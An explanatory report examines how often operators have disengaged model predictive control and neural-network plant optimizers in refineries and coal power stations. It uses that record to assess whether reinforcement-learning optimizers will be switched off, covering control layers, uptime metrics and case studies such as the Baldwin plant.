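# Will operators switch off reinforcement-learning plant optimizers? What the record of advanced process control predicts

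## What is a plant optimizer, and what counts as switching it off?

A plant optimizer is software that chooses operating targets for an industrial process, such as a temperature or a steam flow, so that the process costs less to run or yields more product. Refineries, chemical works, power stations and large cooling plants run such software on top of their basic control systems. The dominant method, model predictive control (MPC), dates from the 1970s. It uses a model of the process to predict the effects of possible moves and picks the best ones. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, counted more than 4,500 applications in a mid-1999 survey of vendors, nearly 2,000 of them in oil refining. Some newer optimizers instead use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns from simulated or real experience which moves give the best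 long-term results.

Control-room operators supervise all of this software, and on most sites they can turn it off. Whether they will turn off RL optimizers sooner than they turned off MPC depends partly on what counts as turning one off, because an operator can remove an optimizer's influence while leaving it switched on.

### The layers above one distillation column

A distillation column separates liquids by boiling point. Feed enters partway up a tall vessel. A heater at the bottom, the reboiler, boils part of the liquid, and the vapour rises past the liquid running down. A condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. Some of that liquid leaves as product, and the rest, called reflux, flows back down the column. *Closed-loop training of static output feedback neural network controllers for large systems* (2024), for example, models a 25-stage column that splits a two-part mixture.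 The lighter component should make up 0.99 of the top product and 0.01 of the bottom product.

Suppose the operator of a distillation column has two main handles, the top temperature and the reboiler flow, as the control consultant Howard Boder describes in *Switching off*. The handles interfere with each other. More heat at the bottom removes the last of the light component from the bottom product, but it also sends more vapour up the column and can spoil the top product.

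The lowest layer of control runs in the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's basic control computers. One loop measures the steam flow to the reboiler about every second and opens or closes a valve to hold the flow at its set point, or target value. Another loop holds the top temperature by adjusting the reflux. Most such loops follow the PID rule (proportional, integral, derivative), which calculates the valve position from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. PID needs no model of the column, which *Control in the Process Industries* (Craig, Aldrich and colleagues, 2011) gives as one reason it still dominates. The operator sees the measurement, the set point and the valve position, and can type in a new set point or put the loop in manual and move the valve directly.

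Advanced process control (APC) sits above these loops and adjusts many set points together. In most plants APC means MPC with a linear model, and it recalculates about once a minute. Its manipulated variables are the quantities it may move, here the set points for top temperature and reboiler flow. Its controlled variables are the quantities it must keep at a target or within limits, here the two purities and perhaps the pressure drop across the trays. ABB's product page, *800xA APC*, describes small on-screen windows called faceplates, with set points and limits for the controller, which also has an automatic mode. Operators at most plants can switch the controller on and off, change the limits, and remove non-critical variables from its control.

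Real controllers can be far larger than the example. *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* (Rohit Patwardhan and Blaine McIntyre, Oil & Gas Journal, 2008) shows one for a crude-oil column with 40 manipulated and 94 controlled variables. With 3,760 possible pairs of cause and effect, even linear MPC can be hard for an operator to follow.

A third layer, the unit optimizer, calculates the most profitable steady operating point about once an hour and passes it down to the MPC. Large sites may add a plant-wide optimizer that runs about once a day. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) gives a longer interval for this economic layer, from hours to a few days. The operator mostly sees the layer as a set of targets, and can either accept them or cut the link and enter targets by hand.

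Much of the money comes from these upper layers, but earning it depends on the layers below. Suppose the impurity in the bottom product must stay under 0.010 and swings by 0.003 either way. The average then has to be kept at 0.007, which takes extra steam. If MPC narrows the swing to 0.001, an optimizer can raise the average to 0.009 and save part of that steam. Qin and Badgwell trace this argument to the engineers who published the first MPC applications in the 1970s.

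The boundary between the second and third layers is blurred in practice, because almost all the MPC products in Qin and Badgwell's survey ran a small economic optimization at every cycle. "Optimizer" is therefore a fair name for anything above the basic loops that picks set points for economic reasons. The effect of a switch-off depends on which layers are still running. If the operator turns off the unit optimizer, the MPC can still hold the column at its last targets. If the operator turns off the MPC as well, the DCS loops still hold steam flow and temperature, but a person has to coordinate them. The conventional control that remains after a switch-off is the fallback control.

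### How MPC picks a move

Seborg and colleagues (2011), in the textbook chapter *Model Predictive Control*, describe a cycle that repeats at every sampling instant.

The controller first makes a prediction from a model. Engineers usually build the model from plant tests, nudging one handle at a time and recording how each controlled variable responds. Qin and Badgwell report 8 to 15 nudges per handle and tests lasting 5 to 15 days. The resulting list of numbers shows how far a purity will have moved one minute after a unit change in steam, two minutes after, and so on. The controller uses that list to forecast the purity if the handles stay where they are. It then corrects the forecast by the difference between the latest measurement and the model's prediction for that moment.

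Next it optimizes. The simplest version in the textbook aims at a single future instant, J steps ahead:

$$\Delta u = \frac{y_{\text{target}} - \hat{y}_{\text{no move}}(J)}{S_J}$$

Here Δu is the change to make now, ŷ is the forecast without any further move, and S_J is the effect a unit change has had after J steps. For example, if the forecast impurity is 0.014, the target is 0.010, and each extra tonne of steam per hour lowers the impurity by 0.002 over J steps, the controller should add 2 tonnes per hour.

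Industrial controllers look at a whole stretch of future instants and several moves at once. In outline they minimize

$$\sum_{j=1}^{P}\left(\hat{y}_{k+j}-y_{\text{target}}\right)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=0}^{M-1}\left(\Delta u_{k+j}\right)^2$$

subject to upper and lower limits on the variables. The present instant is k, P is how many steps ahead the controller predicts, and M is how many moves it plans. The weight λ discourages large moves. Commercial products add penalties for breaking limits on the controlled variables and for straying from the economic targets. If the steam flow has only 1.5 tonnes per hour of room left, the controller cannot plan to use 2, and it makes what use it can of the other handle.

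Then it applies the first move of the plan, discards the rest, waits for new measurements and starts again. *GPU-Accelerated Direct Transcription-Based Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) gives an example from a simulated column. The controller adjusts the reflux ratio and plans 180 seconds ahead in 2-second steps, so it applies only the first of 90 planned steps before planning again. The column reached its target after about a minute.

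This calculation treats the operator's limits as boundaries that the plan may not cross. If the upper and lower limits on a handle are almost equal, the plan can barely move it.

### How reinforcement learning picks a move

In an RL optimizer, the state is the data it reads from the plant. On the column, these are tray temperatures, flows, feed rate and the latest purity analyses. An action is a change it makes, such as a new top-temperature set point. The reward is a score for each time step, for instance the value of the product minus the cost of steam and a penalty for product that misses its specification. The policy is the rule that turns the current state into an action.

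Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and π is the policy. The 𝔼 means an average over everything that might happen while the plant follows that policy, since feed and weather vary. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. Rewards are summed over time because a cut in steam saves money at once, while the resulting impure product may not show up until much later. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) write the same problem as a sum of costs to minimize, which changes only the sign.

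*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a plant optimizer from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane. The state was 50 sensor readings, taken every five minutes from a plant that chills water for large buildings. Each action was a set of 12 values, some of them set points and others commands to turn equipment on or off. The reward was the negative of the energy used in those five minutes.

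MPC uses an explicit model to compute a new plan at every step. A trained policy can choose a move directly from the readings because it learned to account for future effects during training, and that may make its moves harder to explain. But the cooling optimizer also compared options at each step. It sampled about 100,000 permitted actions, used neural networks to estimate how each would affect energy use and whether it would break the plant's limits, discarded those that seemed likely to break a limit, and chose from the rest.

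The effect of switching off an RL optimizer depends more on where it sits in the control system than on how it learned. It can replace a basic loop and move valves directly, replace the MPC, or sit above an MPC. Bloor and colleagues describe a design in which RL sets an economic schedule and an MPC below it keeps the process within its constraints. The cooling optimizer of Luo and colleagues sent its choices to the existing building-control system, which could check and alter them before they reached the equipment and could safely switch back to its normal rules. With a layered design like this, operators can remove the optimizer alone and the plant continues under its previous control. If a policy drives the reboiler valve directly, switching it off leaves someone to control the valve by hand, unless engineers have kept a conventional loop ready to take over.

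### Four forms of disengagement

Disengagement is any operator action that removes an optimizer's influence. In the simplest form, the operator turns off the whole controller with the master switch, and the column returns to fallback control.

The operator can also drop variables one at a time. Qin and Badgwell explain that an MPC treats a disabled manipulated variable as a measured disturbance, so the controller can still account for the variable's movements but can no longer cause them. If the operator drops the reboiler flow on the example column, the controller has only one manipulated variable left to control two purities, and it generally cannot hold both.

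Clamping is less visible because the operator leaves every variable in service but narrows its allowed range, say from ten degrees of top temperature to half a degree. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* describes engineers finding limits "pinched in by operators". Boder describes a refinery where someone had switched off the optimizer over a group of controllers and left it off for quite a while. Boder investigated and found that nearly all the basic controllers were constrained. Operators had gradually clamped most of the limits, leaving the optimizer with nothing to optimize, so it had lost most of its influence before it was switched off.

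The fourth form, ignoring advice, occurs in advisory mode, in which the optimizer recommends a move and a person decides whether to enter it. For example, the optimizer may recommend lowering the top temperature by one degree, and the operator leaves the temperature unchanged without turning anything off. In closed-loop operation, moves go to the plant without anyone entering them, and the settings record each disengagement. Ignored advice can be detected only if someone logs the recommendations and compares them with what the operators did.

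Sometimes a controller switches itself off, which is not disengagement. Two of the major MPC products in Qin and Badgwell's survey turned themselves off immediately when the measurement of a critical controlled variable failed. A simple uptime record doesn't distinguish that downtime from hours when a distrustful operator switched the controller off.

Site rules also affect which form operators use. According to Boder, most plants let operators change limits and drop non-critical variables, so an unhappy operator can clamp the controller instead of switching it off. He says a few plants lock many of the limits and leave the operator little beyond the on/off switch. Those plants will report more switch-offs even if their operators think no worse of the controller.

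### Service factor and effective use

The usual measure is the service factor, which is the hours a controller was on divided by the hours it could have been on, excluding hours when the column was shut down. Allan Kern, an APC consultant, warns in Control Engineering's *Understanding the critical role of metrics for advanced process controls* that controllers commonly stay on while performing badly, so a high service factor is little evidence that a controller works well. Patwardhan and McIntyre make a similar point in Oil & Gas Journal and propose a measure based on how much freedom the controller has. The simplest measure of that kind is effective use, which is the service factor multiplied by the average share of manipulated variables the controller was free to move while it was on.

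Suppose the column's controller has grown to ten manipulated variables, with feed preheat, pressure and some neighbouring equipment added. It was on for 900 of 1,000 available hours and, while on, could move an average of four of the ten variables.

$$\text{service factor} = \frac{900}{1000} = 90\%$$

$$\text{effective use} = 90\% \times \frac{4}{10} = 36\%$$

A second controller that ran for 360 of the 1,000 hours, but with all ten variables free, would also have an effective use of 36%. Its service factor would be 36% too, so a manager comparing service factors would call the first controller a success and the second a failure.

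The calculation needs a rule for when a variable is free. An Oil & Gas Journal article treats a variable at its limit as not effectively used. That is right if the operator has narrowed the limit, but doubtful if the limit is a real constraint, since the most profitable operating point often lies where several constraints meet. For example, a steam valve that the optimizer has opened fully to maximize throughput is a sign that the optimizer is working. It seems better to count a variable as free if its allowed range is still close to the one engineers set at commissioning. Cautious tuning can still keep a free variable from moving much, so Kern would measure the movement itself.

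Published service factors also need careful reading, because the term has no single meaning. A patent, *Performance monitoring of advanced process control systems*, defines service factor as the number of variables the controller is manipulating divided by the number available. By that definition, the first controller has a service factor of 40% while it is on, compared with 90% by the usual definition.

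Each layer also needs its own figure, because an MPC can have a service factor of 95% in a month when the RL optimizer above it never ran. Neither measure works in advisory mode, since the software can be on all month with every variable available and still change nothing. The nearest equivalent is the share of recommendations that operators entered.

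## How often, and why, have operators switched off linear predictive controllers?

Published averages show that linear MPC was on for 77% to 86% of the time it could have run. Those averages are more than twenty years old and may include many hours in which operators had restricted the controller so much that it could do little. Some controllers lose half their value within three years or go out of use altogether, according to other figures. Engineers mostly blame ordinary causes such as poor maintenance, few of which depend on the controller being linear.

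### Uptime

Both averages appear in a 2006 article in *Oil & Gas Journal* by David Shook, chief technical officer of Matrikon, a company that sold software for monitoring controllers. Shell had reported an average of 86% for APC in a survey, and a study of ethylene plants by the benchmarking firm Solomon had found 77%. Shook cites a spring 2002 article by den Bakker, Seppala and Snoeren in *Petroleum Technology Quarterly*. He does not give the number of controllers behind either average or explain how Shell and Solomon treated controllers that a plant had abandoned.

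These results were middling by the standards of the time. Writing for Oil & Gas Journal in 2003, William Canney of the control-software vendor AspenTech reported in *The future of advanced process control promises more benefits and sustained value* that early practitioners had aimed to keep controllers in service for 70–80% of hours, and that users had come to expect nearly 100%.

The basic control loops beneath MPC did no better. Kano and Ogawa, in *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan*, cite earlier studies in which an average of 70% of PID loops were in automatic mode. They contrast this with a monomer plant at Mitsubishi Chemical, where 90% of the loops stayed in automatic for 30 days. The comparison with MPC is rough because these figures are shares of loops, not of hours. Still, operators evidently take over from simple, familiar controllers quite often.

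### Decay

Shook also wrote, citing a 2003 conference paper by Treiber, Sattelmaier and Starling, that MPC and higher-level optimizers commonly delivered only half their original value within three years, and that within five years plants often started a new project much like the first. Calling this loss common is a weaker claim than calling it the average, although people sometimes quote the figure as an average.

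Honeywell's *Sustaining Advanced Process Control Benefits with Digital Twin Enabled Platforms*, a 2019 white paper, gives a similar range from an unnamed survey of APC users. Benefits fell by 30–50% within three years and could vanish within seven. The paper's conclusion gives the first period as five years instead of three, which lowers the implied steady loss from 11–21% a year to 7–13%. Honeywell, like Matrikon before it, was selling a monitoring product.

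The most alarming figure comes from *Plan ahead for APC maintenance* (Control, 2020), by Stephen Mayo, Russell Rhinehart and Sundararajan Madihally, which reports that about 65% of projects are off by the end of the third year at companies that do not regularly maintain their models. It cites a 2008 ARC Advisory Group report, a private communication and Shook's article. Shook's article does not give a 65% figure, but it says that 25% of MPC applications fail within months of commissioning, and that another 40% fail within about three years if they have inadequate support and no monitoring. The 65% is probably the sum of these two percentages. If so, its meaning has changed, because Shook's percentages are shares of all applications, and the first 25% failed well before their second year. Shook names no source for either percentage.

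The same three researchers used a lower figure elsewhere. *Advanced Process Control Optimum Maintenance* (Madihally, Rhinehart and Mayo, 2020) and *APC maintenance scheduling* (Mayo) both put the share at more than half after 18 to 24 months, including controllers that are still installed but perform no better than the plant did without them. *Advanced Process Control Capital Investment* (2020), an abstract for the same conference as the first of these, puts the share reaching "zero performance" over the same period at more than 65%. An Oklahoma State University dissertation, *Advanced process control maintenance capital project management and continuous improvement*, gives 18 to 48 months as the typical life of the software, which runs on process units that last 20 to 30 years.

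These decay figures and the uptime averages can hardly both be true of the same controllers. If a company had abandoned 65% of its controllers and still counted them, its average uptime could not exceed 35%. Perhaps Shell and the ethylene producers maintained their controllers much better than most companies did, or left abandoned ones out of their averages. The 65% figure may also be too high.

Little evidence has appeared since 2020 to settle how often operators switch these controllers off. McKinsey's *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials* reports that in some cases companies have activated or optimized less than 10% of their installed controllers, but it doesn't give the number of cases. There seems to be no recent public survey that gives both its sample and its definition of uptime.

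Practitioners do agree that the problem has lasted. In 2003 Canney predicted that the future would not include "applications turned off due to changes in strategy or operating conditions". But Ford wrote in *APC — Productivity Tool or Shelfware?* (2009) that a large portion of commissioned MPC controllers had fallen into disuse. In 2018 Allan Kern, writing in *Control*, still counted low utilization and short life cycles among the common problems. Ford and Kern both worked for firms that offered other approaches.

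The base rate for RL optimizers is therefore rough. Around 2000, controllers at companies that measured them ran about four-fifths of the time. Neglected controllers often went out of use within two or three years. Nobody seems to have published what share of the world's controllers falls into each group.

### The catalytic cracker

The refinery optimizer that Boder investigated ran on a fluid catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into gasoline and lighter products over hot powdered catalyst. It coordinated separate controllers for the reactor, the regenerator that restores the catalyst, and several distillation columns downstream. Operators had narrowed the limits on many of the controlled variables as well as on the variables the controllers adjusted. Controlled variables can include product analyses, valve positions and the pressure drop that warns of flooding in a column.

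Each time operators narrowed a limit, one part of the unit behaved more like a familiar set-point loop. Boder says operators in such cases may not realize that their own changes caused the trouble. He calls this the most common problem he has seen with multivariable controllers, in both refineries and petrochemical plants.

In an on/off record, this failure would appear to begin on the day of the switch-off. If the controllers had been on for 86% of the time until then, with a fifth of their variables free, effective use would have been about 17%. Patwardhan and McIntyre, also of Matrikon, wrote in Oil & Gas Journal that they quite often found controllers switched on with most of their variables clamped, and they attributed the clamping to poor performance or poor training.

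The case also applies to RL optimizers, because it does not depend on the model being linear. Once operators have narrowed the permitted range to almost nothing, an RL optimizer that must stay within it has almost no moves to choose from.

### Which causes would carry over to reinforcement learning?

Boder lists about a dozen reasons for switch-offs, which fit into seven groups. The list covers only MPC, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from how the two kinds of optimizer work.

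| Cause | Does it depend on linearity? | Should it carry over to an RL optimizer? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or drifted model | Partly | Drift should; poor fit across a wide operating range may shrink |
| Missing constraint | No | Yes |
| Bad tuning or wrong economic target | No | Yes, as a badly chosen reward |
| Oversized controller | No | Yes, unless engineers can split it |
| Lack of maintenance | No | Yes |
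| Lack of understanding | No | Yes, perhaps more strongly |
| Preference for manual running | No | Yes |

Only one of Boder's reasons is about linearity itself. If a process responds differently at high and low rates, a linear controller may work well at one and badly at the other. Engineers can switch between several linear models, as paper mills do when they change grades, but a neural network can in principle learn the nonlinear relationship directly. This is the clearest case in which operators might have less reason to switch off a newer optimizer.

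A plant drifts away from its controller's model as heat exchangers foul, catalysts decay and feedstocks change. *Model life extension for continuous process* (2023) describes the resulting mismatch as a cause of poor MPC performance. A reinforcement-learning policy trained on last year's plant is exposed to the same drift, though retraining may help. It is less clear how quickly drift leads operators to switch a controller off. Kano and Ogawa report stable operation with errors of about 50% in model parameters, but in their 2009 survey of 305 MPC applications, low robustness to model error was the most frequent general complaint, at 26%.

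Bad measurements and poorly performing basic loops would also affect both kinds of optimizer. Many controllers rely on inferentials, which estimate a product's quality from temperatures and flows because laboratory results come too late. They also rely on the basic loops beneath them, and Shook cites several studies in which 40–80% of a plant's basic loops could be improved significantly. If an RL optimizer sends set points to a loop with a sticking valve, it will seem to the operator to perform as badly as an MPC does.

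**Constraints and goals.** Suppose a pump starts to vibrate above a certain flow and the controller has no limit to prevent this. It will keep raising the flow when that is profitable, and the operator will intervene. Boder recommends that designers ask several shift operators beforehand which limits they watch and what they do to relieve them. The designer of an RL optimizer would need the same knowledge from operators, and would have to put it into the reward or the list of permitted moves.

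MPC is difficult to tune because its tuning parameters have no obvious right values. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) describes a controller with one input and one output in which the penalty on movement had to change tenfold to produce a distinctly different response. Even without the most aggressive settings, an engineer would have to choose a penalty between 10 and 1,000. RL moves much of this difficulty into the reward, where someone must decide how many tonnes of steam an off-specification batch is worth.

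Those decisions also go out of date. Shook gives the example of a plant that sold everything it could make and then lost demand, so its goal changed from maximum throughput to minimum cost. The profitable operating point moved to a different set of constraints, which the engineers might never have tested. RL could be worse than MPC on this point, because a trained policy will often need more training unless its designers made prices an input, whereas an MPC can use new economic weights at its next calculation.

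Boder writes that when something goes wrong in a large controller, operators tend to switch off the whole controller instead of isolating the fault. Ford contrasts this with older layered schemes, in which an operator could lose the top layer and keep much of the benefit of the layers below. Forbes and colleagues add that dropping a variable from a large MPC can cause unexpected moves elsewhere, as the controller finds a new optimum with the remaining variables. This problem could be worse for a single reinforcement-learning policy that sets many handles together, because its designers may never have trained it with one handle missing.

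Large applications can succeed, though. Mitsubishi Chemical's olefins unit at Mizushima had an MPC application with 283 manipulated and 603 controlled variables, the largest in the world according to Qin and Badgwell's survey. Kano and Ogawa describe it as a success, and they credit the company's wider APC programme to engineers it had trained to carry out projects on their own. Few sites have that kind of staff. *For Robust, Maintainable Advanced Control, Keep It Simple* (Perry, 2019), an abstract by an engineer at Chevron Phillips Chemical, describes controllers becoming more complex while fewer experienced engineers remained to maintain them.

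Companies usually buy MPC as a capital project and, according to Ford, rarely budget for its annual maintenance. When the project team leaves, a local engineer takes over the controller along with several other jobs. The Japanese survey fits this account. The maintenance problems respondents named most often were transferring engineering know-how (44%) and responding to deteriorating performance (33%), while 7% named operator education.

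Good support can help even when operators have little patience with the controller. According to Control's *RTO pulls profit from polyethylene*, operators at the Chinese petrochemical company SECCO turn APC off if they see any trouble. But dedicated engineers check the key variables at least three times a week, look for the cause and correct it, so a switch-off there is more likely to be short.

RL does not remove this work. Allison Buenemann, a marketing manager at the optimizer vendor Imubit, summarizes a white paper on AI-based APC that a committee of the American Fuel and Petrochemical Manufacturers wrote with an Imubit employee. Its topics include retraining, explainability and change management, so even by a vendor's account, the plant still has a good deal to maintain.

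Even linear controllers can confuse operators. Forbes and colleagues give an example from a paper machine, where two steam pressures control the moisture of the sheet at two points. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target, and the second steam pressure reaches its limit. Separate loops would bring the first moisture back to target and leave the second one wrong. MPC instead lets the first fall below its target, because that brings the second closer to its own. To an operator used to separate loops, this looks like an overreaction. Forbes and colleagues warn that operators may switch MPC off each time they do not understand a move, and perhaps leave it off for the rest of the shift.

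That controller has only two inputs and two outputs, so being linear does little to keep a controller from being switched off. Training seems to help. At Saudi Aramco, which had more than 100 MPCs at 20 facilities, Forbes and colleagues saw clearly better utilization where operators took basic MPC training and talked regularly with engineers, though they give no numbers. A surprising move can also win an operator over. A Mitsubishi operator who had run an ethylene column at constant pressure for more than 20 years was speechless when MPC lowered the pressure and raised production, because it showed how much the plant had been losing.

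But lack of understanding is only one cause among many. Patwardhan and McIntyre list ten main reasons why APC deteriorates, two of which are the inability to explain its behaviour in real time and operator training. The 7% for operator education in the Japanese survey is consistent with this. However, engineers wrote the list and answered the survey, and they may notice a shortage of engineers more readily than confusion among operators on the night shift.

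Some operators switch off controllers for reasons unrelated to the mathematics inside them. Some like to run the unit themselves, and Boder compares them to drivers who dislike cruise control. Others see no benefit in a controller that doesn't make their shift easier. *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* (2013) describes operators returning to old habits some months after the vendor has left, or disabling APC after wrongly blaming it for an incident.

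Operators can also have good reason to distrust controllers. At a North American pulp and paper mill described in McKinsey's article, most operators had little faith in the critical controllers and ran the mill by hand. Several of those controllers had never been properly set up, and some of the critical sensors had never been calibrated. A survey of the operators' attitudes would have shown that they preferred manual control, even though much of the trouble was in the equipment.

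## Were earlier neural-network optimizers switched off sooner?

Coal-fired power stations began installing neural optimizers in the 1990s, and many ran them in closed loop. These optimizers are the nearest precedent for RL optimizers because their models also came from data and were hard for an operator to check. By 2005 roughly half had gone out of use. But neglected linear controllers went out of use about as often, and some well-supported neural optimizers stayed on for about as many hours as good MPC.

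The operator of a coal boiler mainly chooses how much power to generate, and the DCS works out roughly how much coal and air that takes. This leaves open how to distribute the coal and air among dozens of feeders and dampers. The distribution affects both the boiler's efficiency and its output of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a regulated pollutant. A neural optimizer fits a neural network (a flexible formula with many adjustable numbers) to plant data so that it can predict NOx and efficiency from the feeder and damper settings. It then searches for settings with better predicted results.

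Early products could run in closed-loop or advisory mode. *GNOCIS* describes a system that could apply its set points itself or pass them to the operators. British and American power companies and both governments backed the system. A 1998 conference paper from the vendor Pegasus Technologies, *Neural network-based combustion optimization reduces NOx emissions while improving performance*, reports advisory use on boilers of 146 to 800 megawatts and closed-loop use at several sites.

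### The Baldwin Energy Complex

The most detailed record comes from Baldwin, a three-unit coal plant in Illinois that belonged to the power company Dynegy. From 2004 to 2007 the Boston software company NeuCo developed and installed a set of optimizers there. The project cost about $19 million, of which the US Department of Energy paid 45%. NeuCo's own staff wrote the final report, *Demonstration of Integrated Optimization Software at the Baldwin Energy Complex* (James, McDermott and colleagues, 2008), which covers the design, the hours of use and the results. NeuCo had a stake in a good outcome because it was to repay the government from sales of the products (Power Magazine, *CCPI bears first fruit*).

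Units 1 and 2 burned coal in 28 cyclones, barrel-shaped burners that have to keep draining molten ash. The plant had switched to a low-sulfur coal that the boilers were not designed for, and this coal's ash flows well only within a narrow temperature range. If the ash hardens, it can fill the cyclone, and the plant may have to shut the unit down and dynamite the blockage. Nobody could reliably measure the temperature inside a cyclone, so as standard procedure a very experienced engineer judged the colour of the flame through a sight glass twice a day.

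NeuCo's combustion optimizer adjusted the coal feed and air supply of individual cyclones by adding small offsets, called biases, to the settings the DCS had already chosen. The aim was to burn the coal with less air, which reduces NOx, while keeping a flame-quality signal, used as a stand-in for temperature, above 65%. On Unit 3, a boiler of a more common type, the optimizer moved fuel and air dampers. A typical installation adjusted 25 to 50 biases slightly every few minutes. A second optimizer directed the soot blowers, which clean the inside of the boiler with jets of steam.

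Operators had normally been too busy to tune many of these settings, according to Power Magazine. That may have made the software easier to accept, because operators who left it on gave up little that they had been doing by hand.

Operators controlled the combustion optimizer from dedicated DCS screens. A master switch had to be on before it could move anything, and separate switches enabled or disabled each fuel and air bias. The soot-blowing optimizer had only a master switch. Operators could also open a screen that showed the optimizer's latest moves and the objectives behind them.

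James and colleagues plotted the position of the master switches over about 1,450 days. The share of time the switches were on rose on all three units. On Units 1 and 2, operators also generally enabled a growing share of the available biases. These two records provide almost all the data needed to calculate effective use, but the report shows them as charts without summary percentages, so we can't tell whether Baldwin did better than the 77% and 86% averages for linear controllers.

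Most of the trouble in understanding the cyclones came in 2005, and that December NeuCo changed its strategy to focus on keeping them stable. It also added expert rules for when the ash began to flow badly. Operators may have left the optimizer on longer because it now dealt with the problem they feared most, though the charts don't isolate this effect from those of the other improvements made in those years.

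Engineers had connected more than 50 variables to the optimizer on Units 1 and 2 and more than 25 on Unit 3, but James and colleagues acknowledge that many strong ones had yet to be used. The plant had asked NeuCo to start with the problems it most wanted to solve, to limit the risk to units that ran nearly all the time, so this doesn't look like the gradual clamping at Boder's refinery. A low share of enabled variables can therefore mean that a plant is still expanding its use of the optimizer, and only the trend in that share distinguishes this from cutting back.

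Use of the soot-blowing optimizer fluctuated in the last months of the record because the instruments that measured soot on the furnace walls were faulty. While the plant fixed them, the optimizer worked in only one part of the boiler. Earlier, a bad thermocouple had put the older soot-blowing system beneath the optimizer into alarm, and that system stopped cleaning part of the boiler. The operators had been trained on the older system but had little experience of its alarms, and they missed this one. NeuCo's optimizer flagged the missing cleaning before the unit had to cut its output.

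James and colleagues report that the project cut NOx from the furnace by 12–14%, against a target of 5%. They report that heat rate, the fuel energy burned per unit of electricity, improved by about 0.7%, against a target of 1.5%. They say this improvement fell short largely because the plant prioritized cyclone stability and NOx over fuel.

Both results are modelled. The NOx figure adds the estimated fall at the stack to the estimated fall in the ammonia used to remove NOx from the exhaust. The unadjusted measurements showed a larger combined fall in NOx, about 16%, but an average heat-rate improvement of only about 0.3%, and Unit 3's heat rate got slightly worse. NeuCo adjusted for differences in load, weather and condenser condition between the earlier year, with the optimizers off, and 2007, with them on. It could not properly adjust for the declining energy content of the coal. The 2007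 data also left out the hours when the master switch was off. If operators switched the optimizer off when it was doing badly, the comparison overstates its benefit.

### Forty-five days at 95%

In *Why Neural Networks Are No-Brainers for Power Plants*, an article on General Electric's website, Kightlinger reports a more impressive figure for NeuCo from another plant. During a 45-day test on two 730-megawatt coal units that shared a stack, the optimizer was in control 95% of the time and people were in control for the rest. NOx fell by 10% and became less variable. Carbon monoxide rose but stayed below its limit.

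The plant had an unusually strong reason to leave the optimizer on, because the state regulator planned to reduce its permitted output if it exceeded its 30-day NOx limit. Forty-five days is also too short for most of the usual causes of disuse to appear. Equipment changes little in that time, and the engineer who looks after the software is unlikely to have changed jobs.

### What had survived by 2005

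The broadest count is in *Power Plant Optimization Industry Experience* (2005), a report by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research centre whose members are mostly electricity companies. It estimates that 280–300 American coal units had installed optimization software over about ten years and that 100–130 of them (35–45%) still used it. The estimate is approximate because it rests on contacts with 15 utilities that had optimizers on about 100 units. The share still in use differed greatly between products.

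| Product | Installations | Still in use in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Ultramax | about 65 | none |
| GNOCIS | about 20 | 1 |
| Pavilion | not given | about half |
| NeuCo and Pegasus | more than 100 and about 70 | 50–70% |

Excluding Ultramax, which did not use neural networks, the software was still in use on 100–130 of some 215–235 units, or roughly 43–60%. This is hard to compare with the claim that 65% of linear controllers are off within three years if nobody maintains their models, because some of the power-station optimizers were nearly ten years old in 2005 and others had been running for only a few months. But nothing in the count suggests that plants dropped neural optimizers much faster than linear controllers.

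All the surviving systems ran in closed loop. Ultramax was never set up that way, and according to EPRI it stopped operating as soon as plant engineers stopped using it. Advisory software can fall out of use this way without anyone deciding to switch it off. It also didn't help that the vendor disappeared when Pegasus bought it, and that the product won no new projects.

EPRI lists many reasons why plants abandoned the software but doesn't count how many plants gave each one. Some plants no longer needed it. They had bought it to reduce NOx cheaply, and later rules required them to install new burners or catalytic equipment that achieved most of the reduction. Plants also had to recalibrate the optimizer when they installed new equipment or changed coal, usually with paid help from the vendor, and some utilities decided that this cost too much. A few older units lacked the digital controls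 and instruments that the software needed. These problems would have affected a linear optimizer too.

Other reasons came from the control room. Some operators and engineers thought the optimizer made slag and soot worse, or that a smart operator could do as well. Some feared for their jobs. EPRI considers most of these beliefs mistaken, but it accepts that the frequent changes to settings were a real issue at many plants. Operators didn't understand why the optimizer made them and didn't like them, especially while engineers were calibrating the software. Engineers who knew more about power plants found it harder to accept that the software had to keep disturbing the boiler to learn.

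*New predictive dynamic controller reduces NOX while improving efficiency* (Cowder, Hilty and colleagues, 2000) describes Pavilion's neural-network version of MPC at the Keystone and Conemaugh power stations, where operators would otherwise have had to adjust the oxygen level, six or more levels of air dampers and several other variables together. Pavilion later left the power market, and by 2005 the two stations were getting technical support from third parties, while a few other plants maintained the software themselves. Chemical plants also used neural controllers, but there seems to be no public count of how many kept them.

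### The "weird move" and the missing specialist

The control consultant Jacques Smuts presented a survey on advanced control to a power-industry conference in 2011. *Power, Control Two Different Issues*, an article from the International Society of Automation, quotes him on how operators treat the software: "The first time it makes a weird move, the operator turns it off." He pointed out that a power station runs well without it, so the operator loses little by switching it off.

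Smuts's remark is the most direct support for the idea that operators switch off controllers whose moves puzzle them, but it is an experienced consultant's remark, not a measured rate. He was also talking about advanced control in general, which included linear-style MPC for steam temperature, expert systems for soot blowing and neural networks for combustion. If he was right, a strange move is enough to make operators switch off almost any of these systems.

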